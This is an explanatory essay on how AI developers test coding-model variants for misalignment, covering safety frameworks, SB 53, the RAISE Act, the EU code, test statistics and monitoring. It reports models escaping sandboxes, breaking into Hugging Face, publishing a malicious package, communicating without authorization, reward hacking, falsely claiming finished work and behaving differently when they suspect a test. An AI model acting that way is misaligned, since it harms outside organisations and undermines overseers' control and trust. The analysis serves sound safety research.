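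Instead, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards for internal use. It explained that it had meant they are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a severe cyberattack, including tricking people where necessary.

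OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench.

Five days after the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required. The group added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It also said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

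OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through the full testing and governance process. The spokesperson also said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

The disagreement is about one row of a table in the framework. For each threshold, one column describes the risk and another lists the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column. In the safeguards column, the only condition on the misalignment requirement is that the internal deployment be large-scale. The misuse requirement just above it applies only to external deployment. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI wrote conditions into this column where it wanted them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode,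 said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some support too. The safeguards address the risk described beside them, which is that an autonomous model could escape its sandbox or evade monitoring. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough by itself.

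The critics' reading fits the table better, but the dispute over wording may matter less than it seems. A lack of autonomy is one of the five claims that OpenAI can use to *meet* the misalignment requirement. The framework suggests supporting this claim with long-range autonomy evaluations, which OpenAI said it didn't have in robust form. So on the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy or provide other safeguards, and on its own reading, it still needed to know whether the model was autonomous.

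Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that rating out, and he argued that OpenAI should have been equally cautious about autonomy.

The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw it make new progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. The model may well have fallen short of OpenAI's demanding definition, but OpenAI had no good way to show this.

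California's attorney general could have settled the legal question, but a representative would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, no public finding, fine or settlement appears to have followed.

The dispute resumed in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on a lack of autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Others argued that the models had reached the Critical rating, which would oblige OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about that rating, but said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

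### A separate framework for the regulators

OpenAI said in February that it would make the Preparedness Framework's intended meaning more explicit in future versions. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

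The new document doesn't resolve the February dispute, because it has no rule tying High cyber capability to misalignment safeguards. It may also make a similar complaint harder to bring, because the disputed commitment is in the Preparedness Framework, while OpenAI now says the new document fulfills its obligations under SB 53. But OpenAI also says that the two documents together describe its practices, so it's unclear whether a court would treat them separately.

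Anthropic made a similar division earlier. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect. This framework was less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* does go further than the older document in one respect, because it treats loss of control as a risk category of its own. This covers models that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down. However, OpenAI defines the three tiers of this risk mainly by what a model can do:

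| Tier | Autonomy | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly equals a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out evasion |

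One example of Tier 2 is a model that can insert subtle software flaws that survive expert review. A test like Apollo's measure of sabotage ability would help place a coding variant in these tiers much more than a measurement of how often it lies about ordinary work. OpenAI describes most of this tier system as exploratory.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2025). A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any outside evaluations, as Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains.

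Whether a coding variant counts as substantially modified depends partly on the developer. WSGR Data Advisor notes that a company's framework must include its criteria for triggering updates and required disclosures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives specific triggers for updating a model's report, which apply to models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI published a card or addendum for each of the five Codex models anyway, so the distinction has had little practical effect so far.

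SB 53 doesn't specifically require an alignment assessment. Its closest requirement is that a company's framework address catastrophic risks from a model circumventing oversight during internal use. The developer chooses how to assess those risks, and "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A coding variant that regularly lies about its test results could fall well outside that definition.

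Incident reporting requirements are also limited. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes from mandatory reporting. If a coding variant broke out of its sandbox during a similar test, its developer would apparently not have to report it.

SB 53 mainly turns a company's own promises into legal duties and forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer that promised to test every coding variant for deception would have to do so. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz pointed out that the February complaint in effect punished OpenAI for making a good commitment and for being open about not meeting it. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's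 size.

Gallagher also reports an argument for this light approach from the policy writer Dean Ball, who says that the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Researchers are still developing good alignment tests for coding agents, so a test written into law in 2025 might already be obsolete. Gallagher replies that companies shouldn't write the standards they have to meet, and that even an independent audit achieves little if the standard is weak.

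OpenAI lobbied for fewer state-level requirements in 2025, but by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). One critic warned that the added costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher criticizes both laws for letting the companies decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance. If that description is right, a coding variant in New York will need a new alignment assessment mainly where its developer has promised one.

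### The EU's code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers that sign it can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it addresses further training more directly. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the code, OpenAI says it will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is a model whose capabilities "materially change through further post-training," which is the kind of change coding reinforcement learning is meant to produce. Other examples are a serious incident and new uses that materially increase risk.

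OpenAI also reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months, but it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex 29 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and at that pace it could often skip a review under the second condition.

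The first exception has the same weakness as the footnote in the Preparedness Framework, since a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. The code itself is broader than OpenAI's summary, because it lets evaluations assess a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. That makes it the best basis of the three for asking a developer to test a coding variant's propensities. But the code addresses systemic risks such as loss of control, so it supports testing for sabotage and evasion of oversight more clearly than testing for everyday false reports.

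### Companies' judgments about their own variants

These rules rely heavily on developers' own frameworks, so how a company classifies a new version strongly affects what the rules require. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

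When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, according to Gallagher. Google later added that further evaluations confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Outsiders can't confirm this. A developer of coding variants could make the same argument by describing a retrained model as a new mode of an old one.

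xAI's framework did set a threshold for a disposition, the limit on lying that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded. Gallagher argues that excusing the model because it was meant for coding gets the risk backward, since losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts as an agent.

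## How a coding variant could be assessed separately

A separate assessment could give the base release and the coding variant the same disposition tests and report the difference. Some tests would involve coding, such as a repair task that can't be completed honestly, and others would not, such as a scenario in which the model can frame a colleague. Results for the variant alone, like the low rates of covert action that Apollo Research found in GPT-5.3-Codex, give customers a rough idea of how the model behaves. Comparing it with the base release shows whether the safety evidence for that release still applies.

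### Giving both models the same scenarios

Using the same scenarios for both models makes small differences easier to detect. Scenarios in which both models misbehave, or neither does, don't contribute to the difference. If only the variant misbehaves in b of n scenarios, and only the base release misbehaves in c of them, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

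Suppose both models face the same 1,000 scenarios, and both misbehave in 40, only the variant in 30 and only the base release in 12. The variant's rate is 7.0% and the base release's is 5.2%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.1. If each model had faced its own set of 1,000 scenarios, the same rates would give an interval of −0.3 to 3.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

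Anthropic published two comparisons in September 2026 that come close to this design. In one, models faced a simplified simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, with a hacking task they couldn't complete honestly. The released Claude Opus 4.8 never attacked the simulated company, but a copy that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit bad graders attacked it in 38% of runs. No developer would train a commercial model that way on purpose, so this result is closer to a worst case than a forecast for coding variants.

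The other comparison tests the effect of one part of training. Anthropic took a checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it in two ways, one of which used more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. It then scored the models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The average was 5.2 at the shared checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the copy with the extra environments. The developer of a coding variant could similarly give one copy of the base release the coding stage and another copy the same amount of different training, to separate the effect of coding from that of reinforcement learning in general.

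Invented scenarios may not resemble customers' work, so the assessment should also use real sessions. In deployment simulation, a developer gives a new model the start of past sessions and examines what it does next. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated internal Codex tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. Those are successive general models, but the method would work equally well for a base release and its variant. Once the infrastructure exists, a developer can reuse the same sessions and graders for each new model. However, OpenAI notes that simulation covers only risks that occur above a certain frequency in current traffic, while targeted tests can be used to look for much rarer ones.

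### The checkpoint and the working conditions

The tester should use the exact weights that customers will receive, because a model's dispositions can change substantially during reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in the process. Cheating became more common during an OpenAI training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A near-final checkpoint could therefore look better or worse than the released model. Running a smaller set of tests on several earlier checkpoints would show whether the behavior is improving or worsening.

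The harness can affect a model's behaviour even more than the checkpoint does. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the production Codex harness and system prompt could cut this to less than 1% of the rate under the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. Testing only with the simpler set-up would therefore greatly overstate the danger to a typical Codex user. But customers who buy the model through the API can write their own harness and prompt, so results from the Codex set-up alone would understate the danger to them. The assessment should therefore test both models under both set-ups.

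The tests also have to be long enough to include compaction, in which the model summarizes its work. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript from one of its own incidents at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of affirmative answers fell to almost zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. A model's answers about its situation can evidently change after compaction, which a ten-minute test would never reach.

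Instructions also become less effective as a task goes on. Anthropic inserted reminders of which systems were in scope, and Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. A realistic coding test should therefore state the user's limits at the start and give the model a reason to break them hours later. It should also include the highest reasoning effort the product offers, since OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning were more likely to exceed their limits.

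### Repeated runs and unfamiliar tests

A model can behave better in a single run than it usually does. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model realized that its target was real and stopped attacking. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

Repeating one scenario many times is less useful than it looks, though, because runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. If a tester runs each scenario m times and the outcomes have correlation ρ, then

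effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Anthropic's test of biased reasoning used 60 runs, five for each of 12 scenarios. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, were 0.5, the 60 runs would give about as much information as 20 independent runs. Running 60 different scenarios once each would be better for estimating an overall rate, but some repeats are still necessary to measure how consistent the model is.

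The tests must also differ from the training. Anthropic trains models on altered tasks with a legitimate obstacle and rewards them only for accepting failure. If only the coding variant had been trained on such tasks, a test built the same way would make it look better aligned than it is. Developers should therefore reserve entire kinds of situation for testing and tell outside testers which kinds they used in training.

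The comparison can also mislead if one model recognizes tests more often than the other. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, found that a training method reduced covert misbehavior, but the models' growing ability to recognize tests complicated the result. Suppose two models both misbehave 4% of the time when they don't suspect a test and 1% when they do. If the base release suspects a test in 20% of runs and the variant in 50%, their overall rates are 3.4% and 2.5%. The variant looks safer, although both models misbehave equally often when they don't suspect a test.

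Recognition can also make behavior worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the setting was fake. The tester should report how often each model mentions being tested and compare the models separately on runs with and without such mentions. That won't catch suspicions the model doesn't write down. Replaying real sessions helps more, because OpenAI found that realistic context seems to reduce recognition considerably.

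### How many clean runs a rare failure requires

If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of thumb used earlier, that after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The table applies this to an agent that people use a million times a day.

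| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They apply only if ordinary use resembles the tests. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 runs gives a limit of about 0.16%.

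A real fault can be very rare. In Anthropic's training data for Mythos 5, the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior acceptable because the website or application was fake in about 0.025% of reinforcement learning episodes. At that rate, a test of 300 runs has a 93% chance of missing the behavior, and a test of 3,000 runs has a 47% chance. It takes about 12,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agent used a million times a day would do it about 250 times daily.

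Choosing the right tasks makes this easier. The behavior was concentrated in tasks that required operating a graphical interface. Late in training, its rate in the related families of tasks was 0.14%, so about 2,100 runs on those families would probably reveal it. But the tester has to know which tasks to choose, which is why access to training records is valuable.

Comparing two low rates takes still more runs. By the standard formula used above for refusal scores, reliably detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% requires about 23,500 runs of each model if they face separate scenarios. An increase from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300. Testers can therefore use far fewer runs if they make the situations harder, for instance with impossible tasks, so that both models fail more often. But they can't tell from a rate measured under pressure how often the failure happens in ordinary work.

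Long tasks are the main obstacle. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Even at 10 hours each, 3,000 runs would take 30,000 hours, so finishing them in ten days would require running 125 at once. A large developer can do that for an important model, but an outside evaluator probably can't without the developer's help.

### Comparing features before and after training

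Comparing the two models' internal features could make testers less dependent on observing rare failures. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad data. A developer could compare a base release with its coding variant in the same way, using both conversations and coding sessions. Every prompt would provide a measurement, even if neither model misbehaved. If a feature associated with deception had become stronger in conversations unrelated to code, testers would know to write more scenarios about deception.

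Cheating may be the easiest behavior to study this way. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's activations, can detect it. Running a probe on both models during the same repair tasks would show whether the signal became more common after the coding stage, provided that the probe worked equally well on both. That needs checking, because training can change a model's internal representations as well as its behavior.

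These comparisons are more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them, because a coding stage can be expected to change many features for harmless reasons. When Anthropic examined the incidents, evidence from Mythos 5's internals only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. One of the tools, which describes activations in ordinary language, can produce false descriptions. Anthropic's researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, mainly because they had more experience interpreting them.

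### What pre-release testing missed at Anthropic

Anthropic's September analysis covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. These were general models running without the usual safeguards against hacking, but they worked alone for hours at a command line, as a coding agent does.

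In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether the attack was permitted.

Anthropic's audits before release found milder forms of this recklessness and biased reasoning, but did not show that they could be so severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and no solution within the permitted scope. A short test might also have been falsely reassuring. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but during the incident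 the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. One is a misconfigured hacking exercise. Another consists of tasks in software engineering, data work and operations that a model can't complete without probing or crossing its sandbox boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
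|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. This is a good reason to test a coding variant in several kinds of situation, since a perfect result in one is weak evidence about the others. Anthropic warns against reading the percentages too literally, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior.

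Anthropic found no single root cause. It suspects that its newer models improved because it had repaired or removed training environments that rewarded cheating and had added more alignment training. The experiment that continued training Mythos 5 in two ways supports the alignment training explanation. The evidence that fixing the environments helped is less direct. If the environments were rewarding mild biased reasoning, one would expect it to have become more common during training, but it did not.

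Anthropic had something like a paired assessment before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with some early alignment environments and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the version without them, and now says that removing the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

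Run-to-run variation was a fair reason to doubt that the missing environments had caused the gap, but a weaker reason to release the worse version. If the variation came from training, customers would still receive the weights that had turned out worse. More runs could have shown whether the gap was real if the variation came from the tests. A developer should decide how large a decline would delay a release before seeing the results, because a small decline will look acceptable when the model is more popular. The existing tests had also understated the problem, since none of them resembled the situation in which Mythos 5 behaved worst.

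Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. METR is investigating the incidents independently.

### Two failures that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case closer to everyday coding. OpenAI gave some employees a general model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one task, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, so the model got around the sandbox's restrictions and published them there. Earlier models had given up on that step.

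Those earlier models might have passed a test of this situation only because they weren't persistent enough to fail it, and the same could be true of a base release. Coding reinforcement learning rewards a model for continuing until the tests pass, so a variant could break a limit that its base release never got far enough to break, even if it were no less inclined to follow the user's wishes. A paired test would detect the difference in behavior but would not show whether persistence caused it.

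OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long rollouts, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. It then restored limited access. OpenAI found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use. This is encouraging evidence that tests drawn from real incidents measure something useful, although they can't help with the first incident of each kind.

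The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents working on separate hacking exercises gained internet access, exchanged messages without authorization and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their tasks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to do this was unsurprising given existing benchmarks. Capability scores couldn't show whether the models would choose to do it.

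OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. A disposition test made up of solvable tasks would have missed most of the problem.

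OpenAI's later review of written reasoning found that complex cheating and the more serious unauthorized communication had increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. One agent that had to recreate a software library copied the hidden original and earned a reward for it. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security response didn't understand its significance. Including the training records in an assessment might have revealed the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI now plans to test alignment throughout a model's development, even for models it never intends to release.

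OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once. That is probably right about the scale of the break-in, but it is less reassuring about the tendency to cheat on impossible tasks, which OpenAI had already found when codex-1 falsely claimed to have finished work.

### Evidence from monitoring in use

OpenAI gave no figures from its internal monitoring when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but some appeared the following month. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, the monitoring system had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. None triggered the highest alert level, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. The most notable finding was that models were sometimes too eager to work around restrictions while pursuing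 a user's goal.

If there were at least 20 million sessions, moderate alerts occurred in at most one in 20,000. With no top-level alerts, the rate of behavior serious enough to trigger one would be below about one in 7 million if the monitor caught every case, or about one in 3.3 million if it caught half. This is much stronger evidence about severe misbehavior in OpenAI's internal coding than 3,000 test runs could provide. However, the figures combine every model in use during those months, so they don't show how GPT-5.3-Codex compared with GPT-5.2.

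They also exclude work that the monitor didn't cover. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring focused on employees' coding and largely left out research workloads, where the Hugging Face break-in began. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations. The company says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

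OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes read the model's activations, a second model reviews its behavior, an investigative agent and then a further automated investigation follow up, and people respond to what remains. OpenAI tests the monitoring system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams attack the system. Such checks matter when comparing a coding variant with its base release, because a monitor that catches 90% of the base release's misbehavior and 60% of the variant's would make the variant look better than it is. Testers could estimate both shares by planting known examples of misbehavior in each model's sessions.

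Customers' sessions can reveal failures that employees never encounter. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find and diagnose misbehavior from how users respond to it. For a coding variant, this method should work well when a user discovers deleted files and complains, but poorly when the user doesn't notice that a report is false.

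By December, OpenAI was treating these methods as complementary. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing, and discusses the shortcomings of each. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review may soon give outsiders a better idea of how good those evaluations are.
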